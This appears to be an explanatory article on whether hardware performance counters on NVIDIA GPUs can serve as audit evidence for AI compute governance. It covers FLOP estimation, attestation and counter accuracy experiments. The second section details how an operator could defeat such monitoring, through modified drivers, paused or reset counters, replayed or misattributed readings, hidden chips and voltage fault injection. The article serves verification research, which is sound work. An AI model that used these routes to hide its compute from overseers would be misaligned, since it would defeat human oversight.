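# Hardware performance counters as evidence for auditing AI compute

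## What hardware performance counters record and what an auditor would ask of them

A hardware performance counter is a register on a chip that counts how many times a defined event happens inside the chip, such as a clock cycle in which a matrix-multiplication unit was busy or the completion of an instruction. Programmers use these counters to find out why a program runs slowly. The chips that train and run AI models also have them, and they interest AI governance researchers because the readings might show an outside party what a data centre has been computing.

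Suppose a company operates a cluster of 1,000 AI chips and tells a regulator that last month the cluster only served a finished model to customers and trained nothing. An auditor asks for evidence from the chips themselves, because the job logs and invoices come from the company making the claim. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) notes that proposals to regulate large-scale training need a verifier who can establish what a cluster did without trusting the operator's own report. Whether counters can supply this evidence depends partly on what they record and partly on who controls the machines.

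### Event counters, sensor readings and derived metrics

Much governance writing uses "counter" for three different kinds of reading. NVIDIA's GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip that does most AI computation) provide all three. Each GPU contains many identical blocks that NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. The A100, a data-centre model, has 108.

An *event counter* keeps a running count of one kind of hardware event. For example, `sm__inst_executed`, described in NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* for its developer tool Nsight Compute, counts the instructions that a multiprocessor has executed. A chip produces many more kinds of event than it has registers to count them, so designers make the registers programmable. Usually, software selects an event by writing a code into a control register, and the counter adds up occurrences of that event until software reads it or gives it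 another event to count.

Because registers are scarce, Nsight Compute has to rerun the same piece of the program for each further group of counts when a programmer asks for more than the GPU can collect at once. A tool that monitors a working cluster cannot do that. DCGM, NVIDIA's software for monitoring data centres, instead switches between groups of counters and estimates each figure from samples, according to NVIDIA's documentation page *Profiling*. For instance, DCGM can collect multiprocessor activity and matrix-unit activity together on the T4 but not on the older V100.

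A raw count means little without a yardstick, so the software turns it into a percentage. Nsight Compute has a database with a peak rate for every counter, and the calculation is a division:

percentage of peak = 100 × count ÷ (peak events per cycle × number of cycles)

An auditor who receives a percentage from a hardware counter needs to know which cycles were included in the calculation. The matrix-multiplication units that NVIDIA calls tensor cores, which do nearly all the arithmetic in AI workloads, provide an example. DCGM treats 100% activity as equivalent to one tensor instruction every other cycle. A multiprocessor running at 1.4 billion cycles per second would therefore reach 100% with 700 million tensor instructions in a second, and 280 million would give 40%. Nsight Compute also offers percentages that exclude idle cycles. If the multiprocessor had no work for half of that second,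 the same 280 million instructions would give 80% on that basis.

A *sensor reading* is a measured physical quantity, such as power draw in watts. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* describes how NVML, the company's library for managing GPUs, reports power draw along with temperature, clock speeds and other data. Sensor readings rise and fall rather than accumulate, so software that samples them once a second can miss changes between samples.

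A *derived metric* is a figure that software or firmware computes from counters or sensors. For example, DCGM's tensor activity is the fraction of cycles in which the tensor cores were active, averaged over an interval. The averaging discards information. NVIDIA points out that a value of 20% could mean that a fifth of the multiprocessors ran at full capacity throughout, that all of them ran at a fifth of capacity, or that all of them ran at full capacity for a fifth of the time. The recipient cannot always recover the underlying counts, either. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) report in their slides *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* that a group of NVML functions for performance metrics uses continuously running counters, and so misses no bursts of load, but that users cannot retrieve the raw values.

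NVIDIA itself distinguishes counts from calculated figures, but its terms vary. NVIDIA's *CUDA Profiler Users Guide*, an older manual, uses "event" for a single hardware counter value and "metric" for something calculated from one or more events. The current Nsight Compute manual calls all of them metrics. In a settings file for exporting cluster data, NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* gives tensor activity the type "gauge" and reserves "counter" for values such as the number of faulty memory rows that the chip has replaced. Some counts do not come from a hardware counter. A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Difference between thread_inst_executed metrics*, compares two metrics that should give the same number. The hardware produces one, and the profiler obtains the other by inserting counting instructions into the program.

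The looser usage is common in work on auditing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, base their detector on nine "NVML counters", including power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. None of the nine is a raw event count. One of them, GPU utilisation, is the percentage of time in which at least one program was running on the GPU, however little of the chip it used. By contrast, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list performance counters and power usage as separate sources of evidence, with good reason, because power consumption is hard to falsify without physical modifications and can corroborate other readings. An auditor can measure power with a meter on the cable but has no comparable way to count tensor instructions from outside the chip.

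### FLOP, training and inference

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for fractional values. Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix takes about 2*mkn* FLOP, because each of the *mn* entries in the result needs *k* multiplications and about as many additions. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures its speed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. An NVIDIA H100 running continuously at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need about 3,640 days to do that much computation.

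Training sets a model's weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour. At each step, the chips run a batch of data forward through the model, compare the output with the desired one, and then run a backward pass to work out how each weight should change. Inference is the use of the finished model and needs only the forward pass. In a model that uses all its weights on every token (a word or piece of a word), each weight enters one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, so a model with *N* weights needs about 2*N* FLOP per token for inference. The backward pass takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass, as Rahman and Tajdari note, so training such a model needs about 6*N* FLOP per token. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and some 300 billion tokens of training text, this gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, very close to Shavit's figure.

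Training and inference both consist mostly of matrix multiplication on the same hardware units. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models. Training and inference differ more in how they move and store data. In large-scale training, many chips continually exchange updates to the weights, whereas inference needs far less bandwidth between chips. Training also has to keep intermediate results in memory for the backward pass, while generating text one token at a time often leaves the matrix units idle until data arrives from memory.

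Rules on AI development tend to refer to training compute, the total FLOP used to train a model, because it has been a usable indicator of capability. US Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, for example. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) trace the link between compute and capability to scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's performance improves with compute, data and size. They also argue that governments have some chance of knowing where chips are, because chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Training compute is still a proxy for capability, and Shavit concedes that scaling laws cannot yet reliably predict what a model will be able to do in practice.

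### The auditor's three questions

To test the company's claim, the auditor has to find out how much computation the chips did, what kind it was, and which model it served.

Counters come closest to answering the question of how much. If the auditor has tensor activity and clock speed for every chip over the whole month, an estimate for each chip is

FLOP ≈ activity × cycles per second × seconds × peak FLOP per cycle

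The last factor depends on the number format, since the same unit does more operations per cycle on shorter numbers. The tensor activity figure does not show the format, and it combines floating-point and integer instructions, so the auditor needs another source for the format and instruction type. The sum also covers only the chips that the auditor knows about. Even so, the auditor is asking about a quantity, which is what event counters record.

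If the 1,000 chips in the example averaged 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for thirty days, they performed about 10²⁴ FLOP in total. That is enough to train a model of GPT-3's size three times. It is also enough for the same model to process about three trillion tokens for customers, which is roughly what the company says happened, so an auditor can't tell from the total alone whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

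Counters can give only indirect evidence of what kind of work the chips did. The auditor would look for patterns such as heavy traffic between chips at regular intervals, long stretches of steady load, and a characteristic ratio of memory traffic to arithmetic. These patterns can make a kind of work more probable but cannot prove it, and an operator who knows them can try to disguise them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists workload classification and the verification of compute workloads as separate unsolved problems. Verification differs from classifying honest workloads because it has to check a claim that may be false.

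Event counts cannot establish which model the computation was for. According to NVIDIA, DCGM's figures do not even identify the program or instruction that produced them. Finer readings, taken separately for each small program that runs on the GPU, can help narrow down the family of model. Rahman and Tajdari describe one system, WAVE, that does this for inference. But two models with the same architecture and different weights do essentially the same arithmetic, so the counts could be practically identical if the company had served a prohibited model in place of a permitted one with the same architecture.

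Shavit's 2023 proposal, an early and detailed plan for on-chip monitoring of AI training, uses snapshots of a model's weights instead of event counts. A snapshot ties a chip to a particular model, which a count of busy cycles cannot do. Firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip's own control processors, would interrupt the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory to storage that the chip's owner controls. It would also compute a hash, a short fingerprint of that copy, and keep it where the owner could not alter it. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and ask the owner for a training record that accounts for each fingerprint. With one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, Shavit calculates that an owner of 1,000 chips would face about 132 chip inspections a year if inspectors wanted a 90% chance of catching a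 run the size of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model. However, the firmware would have to read the model itself, and Shavit saw no straightforward way for it to determine whether a chip was training a neural network or doing other work, such as climate modelling.

### Four levels of audited party

Counters were built for performance tuning, where programmers measure their own code and have no reason to deceive themselves, and the tools were designed for that use. DCGM's documentation recommends its figures for finding underused GPUs. It also describes a command that pauses collection, leaving the affected readings blank for every GPU and every user that the monitoring service handles. Developers can use this command to free the counters for another tool, but an audited party can also use it to create gaps in the record whenever it wants.

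How much an auditor can rely on a reading depends on what the audited party can change. We can divide this ability into four levels, each of which includes the powers of the one before.

1. **A tenant** rents machines and controls only its own programs. The operating system, the driver and the monitoring software belong to the cloud provider, so the tenant can disguise its workload but cannot edit the readings.

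2. **An operator with full control of the host software** runs the computer to which the AI chips are attached, including the driver that passes readings on. Monfared and colleagues state that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari also consider an operator of this kind, but their results assume that some hardware mechanism stops it from switching off the readings or falsifying them.

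3. **An operator who can also change firmware** can alter a reading before it leaves the chip. This is considerably harder, because chips with secure boot, a check at start-up, accept only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. The operator would need a flaw in that check, a stolen signing key or help from the manufacturer. Shavit raises the possibility that a chip maker and the audited party might collude, a concern above all when the audited party is a state.

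4. **An operator who can physically alter the hardware** can open the casing, rewire a sensor or attack the chip itself. Petrie and Aarne describe a common method, a brief disturbance of the supply voltage at the moment when the chip checks the firmware's signature, which can make an unprotected chip accept unsigned code. Shavit expects that determined owners can defeat on-chip protections in this way, but argues that most physical attacks leave damage that a later inspection would find.

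The company in the example owns its cluster and administers the machines, so an auditor has to place it at least at the second level.

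## Who can change a counter reading before an auditor sees it

Suppose the company's 1,000 chips are NVIDIA H100s, and the tensor cores on one of them were active for 40% of the last second. Before that figure reaches the auditor, it passes from a register on the chip through firmware, a driver, a software library and a monitoring program. This chain is the read path, and the company runs most of it.

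### From the register to the auditor

Software with enough rights may be able to clear or change a count while it is still in the register. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the H100's security by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, notes that in ordinary operation the administrators of the host, the computer that holds the GPU, can freely read and modify the GPU's control and status registers. The researchers scanned the 16-megabyte window through which the host reaches those registers, and 7.94% of its roughly 4.2 million four-byte fields returned a value other than zero. Only 1,042 fields did so after the researchers switched on confidential computing mode, which hides a customer's code and data from the machine's operator and also disables the performance counters. NVIDIA does not publish what each register does, so the scan cannot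 show which fields hold event counts or would accept a new value.

On the H100, the next step is the firmware of the GSP (GPU System Processor), a small control processor that manages the GPU's resources and communicates with the driver on the host. This firmware could alter a reading before the host receives it, but the audited party would have to modify the firmware to do so, which is the third level of control. NVIDIA keeps the firmware closed, so outsiders can't easily tell which readings pass through it and which the driver takes directly from the registers.

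The kernel driver, which runs with full privileges inside the host's operating system, passes the reading on. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel modules, so an auditor can inspect it, but an operator can also compile and load a modified version. From this step onwards, an operator at the second level can change whatever the chip reported.

Some cloud tenants can also change counter readings. Cloud providers often assign a whole GPU to a customer's virtual machine, a software-defined computer that the customer administers. The GPU's driver then runs inside that virtual machine, so the tenant has the same control as an operator over any reading taken there. A provider that wants to monitor such a tenant needs readings from outside the virtual machine.

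The libraries, NVML and DCGM, get readings from the driver and pass them to other programs. Since version 418.43 of the Linux driver, NVIDIA has required administrator rights to read the profiling counters. This stops ordinary users from reading them but not an operator, who has those rights.

A monitoring agent then collects the figures and sends them off the machine. For example, NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service streams readings from DCGM and other tools to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA has made the agent open source so that customers can check what it collects, and describes it as read-only. However, even an unaltered agent will forward a false figure from a modified driver. The operator also installs the agent and could run an altered copy.

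The last place a reading can be changed is the connection to the auditor. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the readings are protected on the chip and that the operator cannot inject synthetic readings into the channel that carries them to the monitor. They state that software alone cannot enforce either condition. Encrypting the connection would keep third parties out, but the operator would still control the computer that encrypts the readings.

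Servers also have a second way to read some of the same data. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a white paper on the H100's generation of chips (Hopper) and its successor (Blackwell), describes the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own network connection. Technicians can use it to read a GPU's temperature and performance counters without going through the main operating system. An operator who falsified readings in the driver would have to falsify these too, or the two sets would not match. But the operator normally administers the controller as well, so the second set of readings makes falsification more work without preventing it.

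### Secure boot and signed firmware

The firmware is the only software on the read path that the operator cannot freely replace. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that each Hopper and Blackwell chip contains a *root of trust*, a component that the rest of the system trusts without checking it because nobody can change it after manufacture. The chip uses it to verify both the firmware and a key that NVIDIA fused into the silicon. During secure boot, the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware in turn.

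Gu and colleagues reconstructed the sequence for the H100 by intercepting the driver's messages during start-up and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents and public statements:

1. Code in read-only memory on the chip checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor, a control processor that starts before the GSP. Some boards have an additional security chip that checks the same firmware.
2. The driver takes the GSP's firmware from its own installation package, places it in the host's memory, and gives the security processor its address with the accompanying hashes, public keys and signatures.
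3. The security processor copies the first part of this firmware onto the GPU and verifies its signature.
4. That first part copies the main firmware onto the GPU, verifies it in turn, and starts it.

The operator's own computer stores the GSP's firmware and delivers it every time the GPU starts. If the operator alters the file, the signature no longer matches and the chip should refuse it. According to the white paper, hardware mechanisms also prevent changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

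These are mainly NVIDIA's descriptions of its own design. Gu and colleagues could observe the driver's side of the exchange, but they note that the handover between processors inside the GPU is hidden. According to the white paper, confidential computing mode isn't meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a conference presentation by NVIDIA and Microsoft (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), lists countermeasures against fault injection among Hopper's features. The countermeasures would cover the kind of voltage disturbances that Petrie and Aarne describe. The presentation gives no test results, so an auditor has little evidence of how well they work against an operator who can alter the hardware.

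A valid signature proves that NVIDIA issued the firmware and that nobody has altered it since, but the firmware may still have faults or report counters inaccurately.

### What an attestation report signs

A remote auditor cannot see whether a chip has rejected unsigned firmware. Attestation is meant to give the auditor evidence of what the chip is running. The auditor's software sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used only once, and the GPU returns a signed report that includes it. The nonce shows that the report was signed after the auditor's request.

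Gu and colleagues found that an H100's report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of some component or configuration, and a data block identifying the firmware and driver versions. The GPU signs the report with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware. A chain of certificates connects this key to NVIDIA. The verifying software checks the chain, uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for its driver and firmware releases.

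According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the records cover settings fixed at manufacture, such as whether debugging is possible, as well as the firmware stored on the card, the firmware that the driver loads, and the state of the protective firewalls after start-up. The report also includes signed plain text, such as software versions, the device type and an event log.

It would be easy to infer that a chip with a valid attestation also sends valid counter readings, but NVIDIA's documentation does not support this. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything that its attestation software states about a GPU. Version 3.0 has 31 entries per GPU. Most record whether a check on a certificate, a signature or a reference file succeeded, and the rest include the hardware model, a unique identifier, the driver version, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. None is an event count, a sensor reading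 or a utilisation figure. **On current NVIDIA GPUs, then, attestation shows which firmware is running and how the chip is configured, but the documented report does not sign any counter value.**

The verifier compares each hash with a fixed reference value, which a count that changes millions of times a second could never match. Signing a count would require a record that holds a plain number. The record format seems to allow this. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, which covers a network card, shows the firmware version stored as a raw value in the first record. Researchers have proposed signed readings for AI chips, but only for future designs.

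GPU attestation also leaves out the kernel driver, where an operator can most easily change a reading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports compiling and loading a modified kernel module on a machine with a Hopper GPU. The user expected attestation to fail because the attestation report includes "driver" measurements, but it passed. According to a reply, these measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly.

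One user's experience is weak evidence, but other documents support it. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* treats the driver as a separate problem and tells customers to turn on Secure Boot so that their virtual machine loads only signed drivers. An auditor could ask for similar evidence about the host through attestation by the main processor (CPU), and approve a complete software image in advance. The company would then have much less freedom to alter the driver, but the auditor would also have to check the libraries and the monitoring agent.

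Confidential computing is designed to protect a customer's workload from the company that owns the machine, so it does not solve this problem by default. Gu and colleagues therefore count the customer's virtual machine among the trusted components, and it has full rights to configure the GPU. In an audit of a company that trains models on its own cluster, that company both owns the machine and administers the virtual machine. The protections would shield the company's work from its own administrators but leave the company in control of the driver.

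In NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service, attestation doesn't necessarily authenticate the telemetry. NVIDIA says the service checks signed measurements of each GPU's firmware and configuration daily or on demand, but its description of the telemetry stream mentions no such signature. The service also collects telemetry from Hopper chips but offers attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin, so the company's H100s would send it readings without attestation. An auditor could instead use NVIDIA's attestation toolkit, which NVIDIA says also supports GPUs outside confidential computing mode, where the counters still work.

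A GPU can also fail attestation because of a legitimate repair. Some Hopper GPUs can permanently disable a faulty memory channel and keep working, which changes the hardware measurements in the report. NVIDIA warns that drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise this repair, so attestation may fail. An auditor checking 1,000 chips would need a way to tell a repaired GPU from a suspicious one.

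### Strong and weak control of firmware

Discussions of chip auditing often include the claim that the operator "controls the firmware". In the strong sense, this means the operator can load firmware it has modified. In the weak sense, it means the operator can choose among the manufacturer's signed versions, change the settings they offer, and decide what software runs on the host.

Operators of Hopper and Blackwell chips ordinarily have weak control. Gu and colleagues, for example, ran one virtual machine with driver version 550.54.15 and another with 570.86.15 on the same H100 server. GSP firmware normally comes with the driver, so anyone who chooses the driver also chooses that firmware. The host's administrator can switch confidential computing mode on or off by changing a setting stored on the card and resetting the GPU.

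An auditor can limit these choices by specifying acceptable firmware versions and using attestation to check them, much as NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* give minimum firmware versions for running Hopper GPUs in confidential computing mode. The attestation report also states which mode the GPU is in. NVIDIA can revoke old firmware, and its white paper lists rollback to older software among the threats that confidential computing mode addresses.

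Strong control, which defines the third level of audited party, is much less realistic for an ordinary company. A state might achieve it, so an auditor working under a treaty would have to consider that possibility. A company that wants to misreport its compute needs only weak control, because the driver, the library and the agent all handle the reading after it leaves the firmware.

Whoever holds the signing key has strong control over every chip that accepts it, which matters more when the operator also makes the chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation depends on trust in the vendor's hierarchy of keys. That trust is reasonable when NVIDIA is a third party, but NVIDIA also operates hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service. In an audit of those machines, the audited party would have signed the firmware and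 published the reference values that the auditor relies on.

Google is in a similar position, since it designs its TPU AI chips and runs them in its own data centres. Huawei designs its Ascend accelerators and also operates a cloud business. AMD mainly sells its accelerators to other companies, so the firmware's maker usually does not operate the chips, as is the case for most NVIDIA chips. These business relationships do not show how well each firm's chips resist modified firmware. An auditor would have to establish that for each chip, and should not assume that other firms' chips have an equivalent of NVIDIA's secure boot sequence or attestation report.

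### How the evidence can fail

Counter evidence can mislead an auditor in six ways, and a valid attestation of the GPU excludes none of them.

- **Altered readings.** The auditor receives a different value from the one that the chip recorded. For the company in the example, a modified driver could turn 40% tensor activity into 10%.

- **Reset counters.** Someone clears a register, or gives it another event to count, so that the total no longer covers the whole period. A record of every reset would help only if the operator could not edit that record too.

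- **Suppressed readings.** The auditor receives nothing for some period. DCGM's pause command has this effect, but innocent causes exist too. When DCGM has to switch between groups of counters, for instance, sampling too often produces zeros. NVIDIA's white paper leaves denial of service out of scope because it protects the secrecy and integrity of a customer's data, whereas an auditor may be most interested in the hours that are missing.

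- **Replayed readings.** The operator sends genuine readings from an earlier, permitted job while the chip does something else. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* identifies this as a danger for on-chip telemetry, along with values that nobody measured at all. Confidential computing mode rejects repeated messages between the CPU and the GPU, and the nonce prevents reuse of an attestation report. Neither protects a reading after the driver has received it.

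- **Readings attributed to another device.** The readings are genuine but come from a different chip. An attestation report contains the GPU's unique identifier, but ordinary telemetry has no cryptographic link to that report. Monfared and colleagues add that resourceful adversaries can virtualise current GPUs, so that the device that software sees need not correspond to one physical chip. Attestation does not establish where a machine is, either.

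- **Omitted chips.** The operator never declares some of its chips, so the auditor receives neither telemetry nor attestation from them. NVIDIA describes its fleet monitoring as opt-in and installed by the customer, which means that it covers only the machines that the customer chooses to enrol.

Better protection along the read path could reduce the first five problems, but it would not help with undeclared chips. If the company had another 200 GPUs in a second building, the auditor could learn nothing about them from accurate readings of the 1,000 declared chips. The auditor would need sales records, inspections or some other way to find out that they exist.

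## Experiments on how accurately counters measure computation

Even if the company with the 1,000 H100s forwards every reading unchanged, the auditor still has to know how closely a reading of 40% tensor activity matches the arithmetic the chip performed. Researchers can test this by running a program with a known number of operations and comparing that number with the counter's reading. Much of the early work was on CPUs, whose counters were less exact than many users assumed.

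### Counter errors on CPUs

In *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations* (2021), an extended version of their 2013 conference paper, Weaver, Terpstra and Moore tested x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make for PCs and servers. They wrote a program of about 227 million instructions in assembly language, so that they knew how many of each kind it would execute, and ran it ten times on each machine. They looked for non-determinism, where identical runs produce different counts, and overcount, where the counter is wrong by the same amount every time, for instance because it counts one instruction twice.

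Most events gained an extra count whenever a hardware interrupt occurred, such as the timer signal that regularly returns control to the operating system. They gained another when the program first touched a new page of memory (a page fault). Nobody can predict how many interrupts will occur during a run, so the extra counts vary between runs. Only a few events had neither problem, among them conditional branches on several Intel generations.

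These errors were small relative to the totals. Weaver and colleagues also ran SPEC CPU 2000, a standard set of test programs, on one Intel machine. Most of these programs execute tens or hundreds of billions of instructions. No program's instruction count differed from its average by more than 711. The counts were at most 0.62% higher than those from a software tool that follows every instruction. An auditor estimating a month of computation could ignore errors of this size.

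The floating-point events had a more serious problem. For the same program, the identically named event for double-precision vector operations averaged 23.1 million on Intel's Sandy Bridge processor and 5.4 million on its successor, Ivy Bridge. According to Weaver and colleagues, some floating-point events include work that the processor starts but discards, some count the smaller internal steps that make up an instruction, and some include instructions that do no arithmetic. They concluded that nobody can use these events to compare machines.

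*The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (Das, Werner and colleagues, 2019) repeated such tests on three generations of Intel processors and found that page faults still inflated the counts. One test program used a single repeating instruction to store a byte a million times. The researchers expected a count of 1,000,007 instructions, but the counter showed 253 because the processor counts the whole repetition as one instruction. Nearly all of the 253 were extra counts from page faults. The counter also showed 246 branches in a program that had none.

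Das and colleagues then examined 41 security papers that used counters, for example to detect malware. Four acknowledged non-determinism, and none tried to correct for it. Results also depended on how software collected the counts. Saving and restoring the counters each time the processor switched between programs raised the average score of a classifier for 14 malware families and a web browser from 0.75 to 0.82 out of 1. Das and colleagues also showed that an attacker could push an instruction count past a detector's threshold by deliberately triggering page faults. This requires no access to the counter, so even a tenant could do it.

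GPU counters need their own tests, because a GPU's multiprocessors do not run an operating system that interrupts them in this way. In *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each multiprocessor on an NVIDIA GPU a different amount of work and had the program record its own start and end times from the chip's clock. The counts of active cycles differed from these records by at most 0.2%, with a median error of 0.0%. The researchers attribute the differences to slightly different start and end points. This is good evidence that the counter is accurate for one event, but an active cycle shows only that a multiprocessor had work to do, not how much arithmetic it did.

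### Deriving utilisation from two readings

AI engineers usually express the efficiency of a training run as model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the FLOP that the model needs according to a formula, divided by the FLOP that the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. Someone must write the formula for each kind of model and build it into the training software. Pedersen, Ahn and three colleagues, all NVIDIA employees, found in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) that only about 20% of the workloads on a group of the company's internal clusters reported MFU. They propose estimating the same percentage from two readings that DCGM provides for any workload, and call the result overall FLOP utilisation (OFU).

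The derivation starts from tensor activity. If the tensor cores do a fixed amount of arithmetic in each active cycle, then

tensor activity ≈ actual FLOP per cycle ÷ peak FLOP per cycle

Utilisation is a ratio of speeds, however, and a chip does less per second when its clock slows down. Multiplying by the clock ratio converts FLOP per cycle into FLOP per second:

OFU = tensor activity × (clock frequency ÷ maximum clock frequency) ≈ actual FLOP per second ÷ peak FLOP per second

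For example, an H100 with 40% tensor activity and a clock of 1,464 MHz, against a maximum of 1,830 MHz, has an OFU of 0.40 × 0.80 = 32%. The clock often makes this much difference. During one long matrix multiplication on an H100, it averaged 1,352 MHz because the chip was limiting its own power and temperature, so tensor activity alone would have overstated utilisation by 35%.

The maximum frequency needs care, because the H100 has two. Most of the multiprocessor can run at 1,980 MHz, but the tensor cores reach only 1,830 MHz in the number formats that AI uses most. The H100 has 132 multiprocessors, and each can do 4,096 FLOP per cycle on 16-bit numbers, so its peak is

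132 × 4,096 × 1,830,000,000 = 989.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second, or 989.4 TFLOP/s

This agrees with the 989 TFLOP/s in NVIDIA's specification. An auditor who used 1,980 MHz would get a peak of about 1,070 TFLOP/s and an OFU about 8% too low. For the GB200, from the later Blackwell generation, Pedersen and colleagues found no public figure for a separate tensor-core clock, so they used the general maximum of 2,062 MHz, which gives the published peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s.

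OFU is convenient for monitoring because it does not depend on the number format, but the same percentage can represent different amounts of arithmetic. On an H100, an OFU of 32% is about 317 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about 633 TFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers.

### Where OFU departs from the real figure

**Padding** is the largest source of error in ordinary matrix multiplication. The software divides the result matrix into rectangular tiles, and the tensor cores compute every tile in full. If the matrix does not divide evenly, the software fills out the last tiles with zeros. With 256 × 256 tiles, a 1,000 × 1,000 result becomes 1,024 × 1,024, and the chip does about 5% more arithmetic than the problem requires. Recent chips run tiles in groups, and the software may have to add whole tiles to complete a group.

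Pedersen and colleagues measured an average overhead of 2–3% and a maximum of about 9% for matrices of at least 4,096 × 4,096 whose dimensions were multiples of 128. With arbitrary dimensions, the average was around 5% and the maximum about 12%. For matrices smaller than 512 × 512, the overhead could exceed 50%. The overhead also depended on which routine NVIDIA's matrix library selected, which the user does not see.

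In these cases the counter correctly measures the operations the chip performed, but some of those operations were padding that the multiplication didn't need. For the library's main family of routines, the researchers calculated the padding from the tile sizes and used it to predict the number of FLOP. The count from NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Compute, was within 1,000 FLOP of the prediction in every case they tested. A single multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion FLOP, so the underlying count of tensor operations appears to be almost exact.

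**Clock sampling** adds random error because the chip averages tensor activity over the whole collection interval, while software reads the clock frequency at a single instant. On the H100 mentioned above, the clock moved between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz during one steady task. To measure the effect, Pedersen and colleagues recorded a GB200 once a second for 3,000 seconds, then kept only every fifth, tenth, twentieth or thirtieth reading. OFU was about 55%, and with one reading every 30 seconds, its average stayed within 0.22 percentage points of the full record in 95% of cases. They advise against longer intervals because DCGM averages tensor activity over 30 seconds at most.

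**Number formats** cause a discrepancy between OFU and measured speed that grows as the numbers get shorter. The researchers compared the speed of large multiplications in three formats with their speed in TF32, a shortened version of the 32-bit format. Based on OFU, the 16-bit format BF16 was 1.85 times as fast as TF32, the 8-bit FP8 3.51 times and NVIDIA's 4-bit NVFP4 6.75 times. The measured ratios were 1.78, 3.27 and 6.10. OFU therefore overstated the ratios by 4%, 7% and 11% respectively, which Pedersen and colleagues regard as close agreement. The shorter formats also need extra scaling data, which takes time to process.

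**Work outside the tensor cores** does not appear in OFU. Each H100 multiprocessor also has general-purpose arithmetic units, which can do 256 FLOP per cycle on 32-bit numbers. That is 6.25% of the tensor cores' 4,096, or 6.8% after allowing for the faster 1,980 MHz clock. OFU can therefore miss arithmetic equal to at most about 6.8% of the 16-bit peak. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, is far below this limit. Pedersen and colleagues cite an analysis in which matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8% of the FLOP in one transformer layer.

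The limit matters more for unusual programs. If a chip's OFU is 25%, another 6.8 points of arithmetic outside the tensor cores would be about a fifth of all the arithmetic it did. A program that never used the tensor cores would have an OFU of zero while doing up to 67 TFLOP/s, so a zero reading does not prove that a chip was idle.

### Tests with known matrix multiplications

To measure the combined error, Pedersen and colleagues ran 500 random matrix multiplications in each of seven combinations of chip and number format. Each multiplication ran for five minutes while another NVIDIA profiler, Nsight Systems, sampled the counters 10,000 times a second. Since the researchers knew the size of every matrix, they could calculate the true utilisation from the time taken. They then compared it with OFU, both as measured and after a correction for padding:

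corrected OFU = OFU × FLOP the problem requires ÷ FLOP counted by Nsight Compute

| Chip and format | Mean error of OFU (percentage points) | Tests within 2 points | Mean error after correction | Tests within 2 points after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.90 | 64% | 0.06 | 100% |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 44% | 0.50 | 99% |
| H100, FP8 | 1.58 | 73% | 0.07 | 100% |
| GB200, FP16 | 1.08 | 86% | 1.04 | 100% |
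| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 65% | 1.03 | 100% |
| GB200, FP8 | 0.64 | 96% | 0.70 | 100% |
| GB200, NVFP4 | 1.21 | 87% | 1.15 | 95% |

On the H100, the correction removed nearly all the error, so padding had caused most of it. On the GB200, it halved the error for TF32 but made little difference for the other three formats, and the corrected figures were about one point too low. The researchers suspect that sampling the counters so often slowed the measurement down.

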